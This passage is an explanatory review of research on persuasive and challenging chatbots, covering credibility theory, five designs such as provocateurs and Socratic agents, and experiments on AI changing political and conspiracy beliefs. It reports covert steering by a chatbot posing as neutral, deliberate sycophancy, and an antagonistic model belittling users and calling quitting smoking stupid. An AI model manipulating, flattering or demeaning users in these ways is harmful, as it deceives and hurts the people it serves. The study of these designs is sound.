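# Designing conversational AI that argues with its users, and the cues that make it credible

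## What is a persuasive conversational system, and how do people decide whether to believe it?

A conversational system is a program that people use by typing or talking to it in ordinary language. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are the best-known examples, and they mostly do what users ask, like drafting a letter, explaining a diagnosis, or planning a trip. Designers build some other systems to question users, argue against their views, or win them over. A *persuasive system* is a conversational system that tries to change what the user believes or does, and chooses what it says to that end. Its success depends partly on its arguments and partly on whether the user finds it believable. Researchers had theories of believability long before chatbots could argue.

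### Three kinds of system

A user who thinks the council should close the city centre to cars might ask a chatbot for help with a letter saying so.

An ordinary assistant answers the request as framed. It drafts the letter, gives cleaner air and safer streets as reasons, and shortens the draft when the user complains that it is too long. If the user had wanted a letter against the closure, the assistant would have written that instead.

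A different system might challenge the user without holding a position. A *challenge* is any turn that questions, criticises or argues against what the user thinks. This system asks a user who supports the closure how people who cannot walk far would reach the shops. When the user says they could take the bus, it asks whether the buses run in the evening, and what the user would conclude if they did not. It would ask an opponent of the closure equally awkward questions about air quality and accidents.

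A persuasive conversational system tries to bring the user to a particular conclusion. Suppose a drivers' association runs a chatbot and has instructed it to turn residents against a road closure. The chatbot tells a user that shops would lose trade, and the user answers that other towns have managed. The chatbot then looks for a reason why this town is different and, if that fails, switches to an argument about ambulances.

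A single turn often doesn't show which system the user is talking to, since a question about disabled residents could come from the neutral challenger or from the drivers' association's chatbot. The difference becomes clear when the user changes sides, because the assistant then supports the new position, the neutral challenger starts questioning it, and the association's chatbot stops arguing since the user now agrees with the association.

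### From scripted persuasion to language models

Computer scientists have treated persuasion as a design problem since the late 1990s. In 1997 a group met to discuss it at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. The agenda in ACM's *CHI 97 Electronic Publications* (1997) included clarifying the words "computer" and "persuasion" and discussing the ethics of the subject. A year later, B. J. Fogg of Stanford University outlined the field in *Persuasive Computers* (1998) and reported that the group had named it "captology", from an acronym for "computers as persuasive technologies".

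The persuasive products of the day were modest, such as a heart-rate monitor that sounded an alarm when the wearer's pulse left a chosen zone, or a CD-ROM on which a cartoon character praised children for eating fruit and vegetables. Fogg sorted such products by function, as tools, media or social actors. The social actor function matters most for chatbots. People seem to respond socially to a computer that has a voice, shows emotion, plays a role such as coach or opponent, or greets, apologises and takes turns, and modern chatbots do most of this by default.

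Fogg also insisted that persuasion requires intent, so a rainstorm that leads people to buy umbrellas has not persuaded them. On this view, machines have no intentions of their own, and a computer counts as persuasive only when it inherits an intent from people. That intent may come from its makers, or from someone who gives it to another person, as when a mother gives her son an electronic organiser hoping he will become tidier. It may also come from the users themselves, as when somebody asks a chatbot to talk them out of smoking. Fogg's later book, *Persuasive Technology* (2003), limited persuasion to attempts without coercion or deception. This distinguishes it from manipulation, which influences people by deceiving them or bypassing their reasoning.

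The designer of the CD-ROM wrote every line the cartoon character spoke. In *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans*, Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel (2026) point out that earlier research mostly studied how people respond to such predefined behaviour. Often a hidden human operator controlled the machine (the Wizard of Oz method). A system built on a language model composes its own turns, and its designers cannot fully predict them. They can only steer the system through its training data and further training, or through the instructions and documents it receives. Vonschallen and colleagues divide the system's knowledge into knowledge about itself (its role and personality), about the user, and about the situation and topic.

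The same model can act as any of the three kinds of system, and a sentence of hidden instructions may be the only difference between them. A general-purpose assistant can also shift users' opinions on a subject its makers never considered. Because nobody intended that influence, it is closer to the rain storm than to persuasion under Fogg's definition.

### What credibility is

Research on believable sources goes back to Carl Hovland's group at Yale in the early 1950s. The group treated trust in the source as indispensable to persuasion, according to Crano and Riffat's *The Demise of Trust*. The standard account for computers is Tseng and Fogg's *Credibility and Computing Technology* (1999), which defines credibility as believability and divides it into two main parts. These are perceived trustworthiness, the impression that a source is well-intentioned, truthful and unbiased, and perceived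 expertise, the impression that it is knowledgeable and competent.

Both parts of credibility, expertise and trustworthiness, are the user's perceptions. They have no fixed link to accuracy, so a system can be credible and wrong. A system can also lose one without losing the other. Tseng and Fogg describe a spell-checker that loses perceived expertise because it keeps flagging correct words. They also describe an information kiosk that loses perceived trustworthiness when it turns out to list only restaurants that have paid its owner, though its information about them may be accurate.

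Tseng and Fogg then distinguished four types of credibility by where the belief comes from. They called one of them "experienced" credibility. *Persuasive Technology* renamed it "earned" credibility, the term used below.

| Type | What the belief rests on | Website example from Fogg's book | Chatbot example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presumed | General assumptions in the user's mind | An address ending in .org | A user assumes that a computer has no axe to grind |
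| Reputed | What third parties say | An award from a computer magazine | A hospital recommends the chatbot to its patients |
| Surface | Simple inspection, first impressions | A professional-looking design | The answer is fluent, tidy and free of spelling mistakes |
| Earned | First-hand experience over time | A year of accurate information | The chatbot's tax advice has held up for three years running |

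Only earned credibility depends directly on how the system has performed, and it requires users to be able to judge that performance. Someone who asks a chatbot about a recipe soon finds out whether the answer was good, but someone who asks about the causes of a war may never find out, and so relies on the other three kinds of credibility.

Tseng and Fogg acknowledged in 1999 that the evidence behind the scheme was thin. They found no solid evidence that people believed computers more readily than human experts, though many writers thought people were in awe of computers. People did judge a technology labelled "specialist" more credible than the same technology labelled "generalist". Errors damaged credibility, and small errors did disproportionate damage. Yet drivers in one experiment kept using a navigation system that was wrong up to 30 percent of the time, an error rate that Tseng and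 Fogg thought people would not accept from a cash machine. A system can regain credibility if it performs well for long enough, but many users will have stopped using it by then.

Credibility also depends on the user. People who know a subject judge a system more strictly, and their typical mistake is to reject one that would have helped, which Tseng and Fogg call the incredulity error. People who lack expertise, or who have already failed at a task on their own, are readier to believe a system, and their typical mistake is to believe one that does not deserve it, which Tseng and Fogg call the gullibility error. They noted that schools and libraries worked hard against gullibility, while nobody outside the industry worked against incredulity. A designer who simply makes a system more credible reduces incredulity errors but increases gullibility errors.

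### How a cue comes to count

A *credibility cue* is a feature of an answer, interface or persona that users take as a sign of credibility, such as a citation, a logo or a confident tone. Two theories describe how such cues work.

Fogg (2003), in *Prominence-Interpretation Theory*, drew on four years of studies of websites with more than 6,500 participants. For a cue to affect credibility, the user must notice it (prominence) and then judge it good or bad (interpretation). Fogg wrote this as a multiplication:

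prominence × interpretation = credibility impact

The formula shows that a cue nobody notices has no impact, however favorably people would judge it if they noticed it. It has no units and isn't meant for calculation.

That explains why two studies from 2002 disagreed about privacy policies. In a telephone survey early that year, people said that a site's privacy policy mattered a good deal to its credibility. Later that year, researchers had people visit and judge real sites, and the policies had virtually no effect on their judgments. The survey drew people's attention to the policy and so measured only interpretation, whereas visitors to the sites almost never noticed it. Any study that asks people which cues would sway them has the same problem. Chatbot users, for example, may well say they value citations but not open them.

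Motivation can raise prominence. In a 1999 experiment, typing errors hurt a page's credibility more when readers had a more critical need for the information, presumably because they looked harder. Interpretation also varies between readers. In Fogg's example, a Bible verse on a news site raises the site's credibility for some readers and lowers it for others.

The other theory concerns how interpretation works. *The MAIN Model* (Sundar, 2008) starts from the observation that people short of time judge by heuristics, simple rules stored in memory such as "experts' statements can be trusted" and "length implies strength." People apply a rule when the cue is present, the rule comes easily to mind, and it fits the situation. They are often unaware of using it and report only that the message felt credible.

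Sundar's contribution was to trace cues back to the technology itself. The name stands for four capabilities of digital media:

- **Modality**, the form in which content arrives. Video can trigger the rule that seeing is believing. It can also strike people as all flash and no substance.
- **Agency**, who or what appears to be the source.
- **Interactivity**, what the user can do. A system that responds to each input may suggest openness or personal service.
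- **Navigability**, how the user finds a way through the material. A ranked list of results carries cues about relevance and recency.

Each capability provides cues that trigger heuristics, which people use to judge quality and then credibility. Agency matters most for chatbots because its cues trigger the *machine heuristic*, the rule that a machine is objective and free from ideological bias. Sundar inferred this heuristic from an experiment in which people read identical online news stories. Readers rated the stories higher in quality when they believed the computer, rather than news editors, had chosen them. They gave the highest ratings when they believed other users had chosen the stories, which Sundar attributed to a bandwagon heuristic, the rule that if others like something, I should too.

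Sundar offered the machine heuristic as a probable explanation for those ratings, but the ratings do not show what the readers were thinking. He also describes a competing heuristic, in which people treat an interface that looks or sounds human as a social being and see it as less mechanically objective. He expects this response to humanlike interfaces, which may help them with emotional subjects and hurt them where people want impartiality. A chatbot is labelled a machine but behaves like a person, so it can trigger either heuristic. The MAIN model can't be used to predict which one people will apply. Most of its pairs of competing heuristics have the same limitation, so the model is more useful for deciding what to test than for predicting results.

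The machine heuristic is also unsafe to rely on when judging persuasive systems, because a chatbot that an operator has told to argue against a road closure is about as impartial as the operator.

### Weighing arguments or going by cues

The central claim of the elaboration likelihood model is that the influence of these cues depends on how hard the user is thinking. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the model from the late 1970s and set it out in full in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986). "Elaboration" means careful thought about the arguments. The model assumes that people want to hold correct attitudes but cannot scrutinise every message. When they have both the motive and the ability to think, persuasion takes the *central route*, and whether they are persuaded depends mainly on the quality of the arguments. If either is missing, persuasion takes the *peripheral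 route*, and people rely on cues such as an expert source or the sheer number of arguments. The routes are the ends of a continuum, and most real cases fall between them.

In *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann (1983) gave 160 students a booklet of twelve advertisements, including one for an invented disposable razor called Edge. To give some students a reason to pay attention, they said that the razor would soon be sold locally and that the students could choose a brand of razor as a gift. They told the others that it would not reach their area soon and offered them a different kind of product as a gift. The razor advertisement made either strong or weak arguments and featured either sports celebrities or ordinary citizens as endorsers. Argument quality had more effect on the students with a stake in the choice, while celebrity endorsement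 had more effect on the others.

In an earlier experiment by Petty and Cacioppo that used shampoo, the endorsers' good looks influenced both groups equally. Petty and colleagues suspected that the endorsers' hair had served as evidence that the shampoo worked. So the same feature can act as a cue or as an argument. Ten facts in a chatbot's answer can persuade careful readers by their quality and hurried readers by their number.

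According to Petty and Cacioppo, attitudes formed by the central route last longer, resist counterarguments better and predict behaviour more accurately than those formed by the peripheral route. But thinking hard does not guarantee a true conclusion. The model allows for biased elaboration, in which people think at length but mostly to defend what they already believed. A careful reader can also believe a false claim they have no means of checking.

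Some psychologists, including Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), doubt that persuasion works through two qualitatively different routes. In their "unimodel", as summarised by Vonschallen and colleagues, arguments and cues are both evidence, and people reason from either in the same way. "An expert says so" is then a premise like any other. Although the two camps disagree about the mechanism, both accept that motivation and ability govern how well people use the information they are given, and a designer can act on that without settling how many routes there are.

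### Knowing that someone is trying to persuade you

Besides judging messages, people form theories about the sender. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, argued that earlier work had ignored what people know about persuaders' goals and tactics, and how they use that knowledge to cope with persuasion. A shopper who hears "only two left at this price" may recognise the line as a sales tactic and discount it. The model also includes what the target knows about the persuader and the topic, and what the persuader knows about the target.

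People are usually thought to resist persuasion once they recognise it, and most studies support this. *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies), found that persuasion knowledge mostly makes people cope more actively and think less well of the marketer's actions. The results vary considerably, though, and recognition can even help the persuader. In *Beyond Skepticism*, Isaac and Grayson (2017) found that when people regard a tactic as credible, thinking about it can make them view the persuader and the offer more favourably. For example, a customer may reasonably welcome a salesperson pointing to independent test results, even while recognising this as a tactic.

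People also need to recognise persuasion in order to resist it. Williams, Fitzsimons and Block (2004) contrasted open persuasion, which people are likely to filter through their persuasion knowledge, with questions, which can change people's behaviour without their being aware of it. The neutral challenger described earlier may therefore influence users through questions that seem merely curious, and a persuasive system could deliberately use the same approach. Most of this research concerns marketing, and people have had a lifetime to learn marketers' tactics but much less practice with chatbots.

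### Measuring trust, reliance and persuasion

Reports often say that people "trust" an AI when they mean one of three different things, and researchers measure each of them differently.

*Trust* is a user's attitude that they can depend on the system. Researchers measure it with rating scales, for instance by asking people to rate their agreement with "I can depend on this system" from 1 to 7. Scales for credibility work the same way.

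*Reliance* is the behaviour of acting on the system's advice, whatever the user thinks of it. In a typical study, people answer a question, see what the system recommends, and then give a final answer. Researchers count how often people switch to the recommended answer when their first answer differed from it. Trust and reliance often differ. For example, a driver may rate a navigation system poorly but follow it anyway because the traffic is moving.

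A switch rate does not show whether people relied on a system wisely. Suppose two people each disagree with a system 100 times, and the system is right in 80 of those cases. Both switch to its answer 60 times. The first person switches only when the system is right. The second switches in all 20 cases where it is wrong and in only 40 of the 80 where it is right. *Calibration*, the match between how far people rely on a system and how often it is right, is much better in the first person, but detecting this requires counting switches to right and wrong answers separately.

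*Persuasion* is a change in belief or attitude. Researchers commonly measure it by asking people to rate their position on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. Suppose a group's average support for the road closure falls from 60 to 52 after its members talk to the drivers' association's chatbot, while support in a control group that chatted about something unrelated falls from 60 to 59. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two changes, 7 points. People can change their minds without trusting the system if the argument seems good enough.

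Researchers often call these points *percentage points* because the scale runs to 100. A drop of 7 points from 60 is a drop of nearly 12 percent, not 7 percent, and it does not mean that 7 percent of people changed sides. Studies that count people, such as the share who would sign a petition, also report percentage points. In those studies, a rise from 40 to 47 percent does mean 7 more people in every hundred.

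Other studies report effects in *standard deviations*. The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average, and dividing an effect by it makes results from different scales comparable. If opinions on the closure have a standard deviation of 28 points, a 7-point effect is 0.25 standard deviations. If opinions also follow a bell curve, the average person in the persuaded group would oppose the closure more strongly than about 60 percent of the control group, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. On a subject where people largely agree and the standard deviation is 14, the same 7-point effect would be 0.5 standard deviations.

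Both measures are averages. A 7-point effect could mean that everybody moved by 7 points, or that one person in five moved by 35 and the rest didn't move. A rating taken a minute after the conversation also can't show whether the change will last, so some researchers ask again weeks later.

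## What forms can an AI that challenges its user take?

Most of the designs that researchers have proposed since 2024 for chatbots that challenge their users take one of the five forms below. In some forms, the system finds the weak point in the user's thinking, while others leave that to the user. Only some of the five argue for a conclusion. Any of them could respond to a user who says that closing a high street to cars always helps its shops.

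### The provocateur

Sarkar (2024), in *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey*, proposed that AI should sometimes act as a "provocateur" instead of an assistant. The article opens with a history professor who asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot how to evaluate the legacy of Thomas Jefferson and got a bland summary of the consensus. A fact-checker would not have helped much, because the problem was not a factual error. Historians learn to ask who constructed an account, why, and from what sources, and Sarkar wanted software to prompt such questions in ordinary office work. A provocateur points out thin arguments, hidden assumptions and missing alternatives in a draft report or email instead of writing it. It may also prompt the user to consider whether the work is worth doing at all.

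*When Copilot Becomes Autopilot* (Sarkar, Xu and colleagues, 2024) followed the same year with a prototype tool for shortlisting, the job of picking a few rows (applicants, flats, films) out of a large spreadsheet. The user uploads the data and describes the aim, and the model proposes up to five criteria. Each criterion appears on a card that the user can edit, weight or delete, along with a short criticism called a provocation. The model has instructions to state the risk of using each criterion and to name alternatives. Even where there is no risk, it must "suggest a case where the opposite of the criteria is better".

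The prototype criticises the AI's own suggestions, whereas Sarkar's article had described a critic of the user's work. In both, the system finds a possible flaw, and the user decides whether it matters and what to change.

### Antagonistic AI

Cai, Arawjo and Glassman (2024) thought commercial chatbots had become servile, and in *Antagonistic AI* they asked what people might gain from systems that are rude, dismissive or confrontational. They described three kinds of antagonism. Adversarial antagonism treats the user as an opponent in a game that only one side can win, argumentative antagonism opposes the user's beliefs or ideas, and personal antagonism attacks the user's behaviour, looks or character. They hoped the benefits would include stronger ideas, resilience to hostile people, and entertainment.

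One experimental chatbot, Debbie Downer, used a language model instructed to be purposefully negative, refuse to answer questions, and belittle and critique whatever the user wrote. In response to a plan for an overnight exhibition about dreams, it called the idea pretentious and said others had done it to death. The reply contains a usable objection, that the idea isn't new, but the user has to look past the scorn to find it.

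One of the three researchers found that Debbie Downer improved their brainstorming and kept using it. The paper offers little evidence beyond this, since it relies on the researchers' trials on themselves and a two-hour workshop in which 17 people invented imaginary products. The trials also showed the danger of telling a model to oppose everything, since it will oppose good decisions too. Llama 2 told one of the researchers that quitting smoking was a stupid idea.

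Han and Martelaro (2026), in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, built an agent to challenge design students who were reworking a city website where residents report potholes and graffiti. Professional designers had told them that constructive conflict needs to be sharp, so they gave the agent an adversarial tone, but it attacks only the proposal. It posts four sticky notes on a digital whiteboard, each naming a stakeholder, such as a resident or a city employee, and a specific complaint. The student labels the notes as useful or not, discards some, and then gets four more based on those choices.

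### The Socratic agent that refuses to advise

Socratic questioning challenges a view by asking about its premises instead of stating a counterargument. In *Trust by Design*, Hassan, Aboromi and Unkelos-Shpigel (2026) used it in CASELy, a chatbot that helps university students reflect on social and emotional situations. They aimed to limit the system's authority, since users cannot rely too heavily on its advice if it never gives any.

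A student reads a realistic scenario from academic life and writes a response, which the software analyses against five social and emotional competencies. The chatbot then asks one open question per turn, and may draw only on what the student has written. It may not advise, recommend or interpret, so the student does nearly all the reasoning. The chatbot ends the dialogue with a summary in the student's own language.

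The evidence for CASELy is very thin. Hassan and colleagues report a user-experience questionnaire score of 1.5 with the dialogue and 0 without it, but only four students took part, one of them without the dialogue. The questionnaire also measures what people think of a product rather than calibration. Nor does CASELy fully refuse to advise, because its analysis before the dialogue lists areas for improvement and suggests practice exercises.

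Other Socratic systems are less strict. *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations* (von Davier, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes ArtBot, which discusses paintings with people looking at them. It might ask whether a viewer's interpretation changes on learning that the artist worked during a revolution. That question introduces a fact, which CASELy's rules forbid. CASELy can help users notice that two of their beliefs conflict, but it can't help someone who is missing information.

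### The sparring partner

de Jong, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *Confirmation Bias as a Cognitive Resource in LLM-Supported Deliberation*, proposed using a chatbot to prepare people for a discussion with other people. They build on a theory by Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who argue that human reasoning evolved for arguing with others. On this theory, confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes, does little harm in a group that wants the truth. Each member builds the best case for one side, and the others look for holes in it.

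The preparation has three steps:

1. People work out their position without any AI, so that it is their own and they have a reason to defend it.
2. The model helps them put the case clearly and find examples. It affirms their reasoning a little, which de Jong and colleagues openly call sycophancy, to make them more invested in it.
3. The model asks probing questions and raises the objections that the group is likely to raise. It must not act as judge, in case people defer to its verdict.

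The user and the group do the reasoning that counts, and the model runs a rehearsal. De Jong and colleagues propose this but have not tested it.

The term "sparring partner" comes from boxing. Herrmann (2026), in *AI as a Sparring Partner*, searched the literature and found many papers that used the phrase but no clear definition. Herrmann defines it as a system that combines cooperation with competition, at a level that neither overstretches nor underchallenges the user. Users should come away feeling that they are, or could become, better than the AI. Some sparring systems train only skill. *PolyDebate* (Yin et al., 2026) describes a debating game that assigns the learner and the AI to opposite sides of a motion. They go through an opening speech, cross-examination, rebuttal and closing speech, and the game scores the learner's turns.

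### The open advocate

An open advocate is a persuasive system that states its aim and then argues its case with evidence. The clearest example comes from research on conspiracy theories, although the chatbot in the original experiments was not open about its aim. According to *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), participants explained why they believed a theory, and the researchers instructed the chatbot to reply persuasively but respectfully, with counterarguments tailored to those reasons. They introduced it to participants as a neutral AI.

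In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), participants named a theory and gave their evidence for it. The model turned this into a single statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100 before and after the model argued against it over several turns. The researchers added one condition in which they told participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and another in which they presented the exchange as a debate. Belief fell in both conditions, about as much as it did when the AI had seemed neutral.

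In this form, the system supplies both the counterargument and the evidence. Users have to judge whether the argument is sound, but they can finish the conversation without coming up with any new ideas.

### One claim, five replies

Suppose the user says that closing a high street to cars always helps its shops, because people on foot stop and look in the windows. The replies below are invented to follow each form's rules, as are the street and figures in the last one.

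| Form | Reply | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Provocateur | A note beside the sentence in the user's draft: "'Always' covers every street. Which shops rely on customers who collect heavy goods by car? Would 'often' be safer?" | Decide whether the objection matters, then revise the sentence |
| Antagonistic AI | "Always? You've checked them all, have you? Do tell the man who sells washing machines that his customers can carry them to the bus." | Find the objection inside the mockery, and put up with the mockery |
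| Socratic agent | "You said that closing the street always helps its shops. What would you count as a shop being helped?" | Define the terms, and find any problem unaided |
| Sparring partner | "Your point about people stopping at windows is a good one. At the meeting, someone may say that looking isn't buying. How will you answer?" | Prepare a defence, then try it on real opponents |
| Open advocate | "My aim is to persuade you that closures help some streets and hurt others. People on foot may well stop more often. But takings on Station Road fell by 8 percent in the year after it closed to cars, because most of its customers came from villages with no bus." | Check the evidence, then answer it or change position |

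The weak point in the claim is the word "always", because a single street that lost trade by closing to cars refutes it. The advocate provides such a street, and a user who trusts the figure could drop the claim after one turn, even if the figure is wrong.

The Socratic agent never mentions a street that did badly, so a user who has only heard of successful closures could answer all its questions consistently and remain just as sure. The sparring partner may similarly leave the user better at defending a false claim, and someone at the meeting would then have to know it is false to correct it. The provocateur points out the problem directly, but it also offers a quick fix, and a user can change "always" to "often" without thinking about shops.

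### When to interrupt, where, and how hard

Most of these researchers want users to think before they get help from the AI. De Jong and colleagues worry that people who see a model's suggestions too early will converge on them. Han and Martelaro's agent stayed silent for the first 20 to 30 minutes while students sketched their ideas, but it collected their text, images and speech during that time. ArtBot uses what von Davier and colleagues call content gates, which require users to write something of their own before they get more help. Privy, the same group's tool for helping developers spot privacy risks in AI products, uses them too. A gate is a form of friction, a deliberate constraint that makes the user do or consider something before getting an answer.

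Technical limits can also determine when an AI challenges its user. The model behind the shortlisting prototype usually took 15 to 60 seconds to respond, so Sarkar and colleagues generated the provocations together with the suggestions to spare users a second wait. Users therefore saw each suggestion and its provocation at the same time, whether or not that was best.

Sarkar doubted that chat was the right place for provocations, because constant criticism would frustrate people, and preferred something closer to a notation, such as a map of the arguments for and against a claim. Users can read notes beside the work when it suits them, but such notes are easy to ignore. *It makes you think* (2025), a study of how people experienced written provocations, found that some couldn't interpret them or didn't know how to act on them. One participant compared such text to "legal jargon fluff". The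 study suggested adding explanations, and at least a button to accept or reject each point. Designers have less choice of format for the Socratic agent and the advocate, since each of their turns depends on the user's last answer.

An AI can challenge its user harder by being ruder, raising more objections or choosing a more personal target, and designers can increase one of these without the others. They can also let users choose what the AI challenges. On Han and Martelaro's whiteboard, students could put the decisions they wanted to keep in a frame marked "Consensus" and those they wanted challenged further in one marked "Command". One fixed setting is unlikely to suit everybody. In the small trials of ArtBot and Privy, people who knew the subject sometimes found the challenges condescending, while beginners sometimes took the system for an expert.

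Users also need a way to end the challenge. They can delete a card or sticky note. CASELy ends its dialogue with the summary, and Herrmann suggests stopping when users can answer all the sparring partner's questions or predict what it will come up with. Cai and colleagues want an emergency stop that works at any moment, like a safeword. A persuasive system probably needs a stopping rule most, because its instructions favour continuing until the user agrees.

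### Consent, context and framing

Cai and colleagues set three conditions for using antagonism responsibly.

Consent means that users opt in after a thorough briefing, which could include warnings from earlier users, and stay in control throughout. It covers only what they agreed to, so someone who asks for harsh criticism of an idea has not agreed to an attack on their identity. The person being challenged should be the one who consents. One workshop team invented Tough Love, a system that gives brutal feedback at work, and the discussion stressed that the employee, not the employer, should control it.

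Context covers the user's mood, temperament and circumstances. An insult that helps one person may hurt another, or hurt the same person on a different day. Workshop teams imagined inferring mood from social media activity or brain sensors. Cai and colleagues thought such measurements were still inadequate and recommended asking users whether they feel ready.

Framing means explaining why the system behaves as it does and what role it is playing. Another team proposed the Coming-Out Assistant, which would play hostile parents so that young LGBTQ people could rehearse a difficult conversation. Without framing, that hostility would just be abuse. Cai and colleagues also recommend a debriefing afterwards.

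The same conditions suit gentler systems. A user who wants comments on a letter about the high street has agreed to criticism of the letter, but probably not to jokes about washing machines. Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee safety, though. Cai and colleagues accept that fully briefed people can still be harmed, and that harassers could also use a model that can play a homophobic parent. Consent is also harder to give when nobody can predict exactly what the model will say. For example, the researcher who heard that quitting smoking was stupid had agreed to antagonism, but presumably not to bad medical advice.

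### Can a question steer as much as an assertion?

Critics of the Socratic form can argue that it only looks more respectful than advocacy, and some systems support this criticism. *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents LFTutor, which discusses a flawed argument with a learner who thinks it is sound. On each turn, LFTutor breaks the learner's reply into a claim, the evidence for it, and the assumption that connects them. It asks for the evidence or assumption if either is missing, and refutes the argument if it is complete but faulty. The tutor's conclusion is fixed from the start, and the paper counts it as a failure if a tutor changes its stance or follows the learner without giving direction.

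The difference between asking a question and giving advice can be small. Privy, for example, phrases its privacy recommendations as questions. One is how a developer could encourage users to review their sharing settings regularly, which amounts to advising the developer to do so.

Questions may influence people more than assertions do. Sarkar and colleagues cite research in which students who came up with their own arguments against their beliefs were more likely to change their attitudes than students who summarised other people's. Williams and colleagues argued that people may not notice that a question is influencing them.

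CASELy's rule is a partial answer. "What would you count as a shop being helped?" adds nothing to what the user said, whereas "What about customers who can't carry a washing machine home?" implies that such customers exist. But the system still chooses which word to ask about, so it can still influence where the user looks for problems. A question about "always" prompts the user to look for exceptions, while a question about "helps" may not.

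A better reply is that steering isn't wrong when the user knows where it leads. People who sign up to learn about fallacies expect the tutor to lead them to one in the text. The objection applies to a system that steers toward a fixed conclusion while presenting its questions as simple curiosity. The pretense becomes apparent when the user switches sides, as it did with the drivers' association's chatbot.

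Today's models may not pose in this way unless told to. In the audit *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), models explicitly told to persuade relied even more on information and dropped the techniques that prompt people to reflect. But a developer could easily instruct them differently.

### Does a system with no stake only perform disagreement?

De Jong and colleagues, who work in this field, write that language models' arguments can feel artificial because the models have no real goals, beliefs or social stakes. The shortlisting prototype is clearly open to this criticism, since its instructions call for an objection even when there is nothing to object to.

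Users can notice when a chatbot's disagreement is an act. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) describes a chatbot that always took the opposite side. When users changed their minds, it switched sides too, and they found it less trustworthy. For example, if a user conceded that closing a high street can hurt shops, such a chatbot would then argue that the closure helps shops.

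AI can also be poor at challenging people. In a pilot study, Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o simulate conversations between a teacher and a student who believed a fallacy. Of these conversations, 53 percent contained no explicit challenge to the student.

Han and Martelaro point out that people also perform disagreement. Groups have long appointed a devil's advocate to oppose the prevailing view, and colleagues may come to dislike the person who does it. Giving the role to a machine avoids this problem. But the research Han and Martelaro cite also found that people argue less convincingly for points they don't believe, which suggests that sincerity matters, at least in humans.

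There is a stronger reply on questions of fact. If Station Road lost trade because it closed to cars, that counts against the claim that such closures always help trade, no matter who mentions it or why. This fits the results of Costello and colleagues, in which the AI still had an effect when its aim was announced, but a much smaller one when it was told to persuade without facts and arguments. An advocate with a declared position has no need to switch sides, and *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* likewise favours designs in which no single chatbot has to change position.

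The objection still applies when the user needs to know whether people actually disagree. When a shopkeeper opposes a closure, the user learns that at least one shopkeeper minds enough to say so, whereas a sticky note attributing the same complaint to an invented shopkeeper shows only that a model could produce it. Han and Martelaro did tell their students that the notes were synthetic. De Jong and colleagues leave the actual disagreement to the group, where the user can find out who objects.

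## How far can a conversation with an AI change what people believe?

Of the five forms, only the open advocate tries to change a belief outright, and researchers have tested this kind of persuasion on tens of thousands of people. In paid experiments, a text conversation of about 15 minutes moves political attitudes by roughly 13 points on a 100-point scale, more than champion debaters can. Most of that change fades within months. People's views hardly change when a chatbot slips its arguments into their everyday use of it.

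### From conspiracy theories to politics

Many psychologists thought that facts would do little against conspiracy theories because the theories meet a need, such as for certainty or control. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected instead that the facts offered had been too general. Two people may believe the same theory because of different evidence, and a standard rebuttal may address neither person's. The researchers therefore used the tailored chatbot described earlier, which ran on GPT-4 Turbo and became known as DebunkBot.

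The conversation had three rounds and took about eight minutes. In the first experiment, belief in the theory fell by 16.8 points more than in a control group that chatted about something else, and in the second it fell by 12.3 points more. Ten days and two months after the first experiment, belief showed no sign of recovering. Belief also fell among people who said the theory was extremely important to their view of the world, but only by about 6 points.

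In 2026 the journal *Science*, which had published the study, warned readers about errors in it. Phelan reported in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had not screened participants exactly as the article described, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own. That September, Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted corrected files as a new version of *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people instead of 2,190, and belief still fell on average by about 20 percent of its starting level. The figures of 16.8 and 12.3 points come from the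 original analysis.

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues studied what makes a chatbot persuasive on ordinary political issues. Almost 77,000 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 issues. A conversation moved people about 3 points further than a 200-word message from the same model. Bigger models persuaded more, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used in their initial training. But two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently afterwards. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

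The researchers also tried eight persuasion strategies. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which recasts a case in terms of the listener's values, did worse than the simple instruction. The best predictor of success was *claim density*, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. Across the strategies, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues inferred that AI might out-persuade even elite humans, who can't produce facts as quickly.

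### AI against champions and professionals

Several of the same researchers then tested that prediction. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100. They then had a typed conversation, usually about 14 minutes long, with a randomly assigned human or AI persuader, without being told which, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, all instructed to persuade by providing information.

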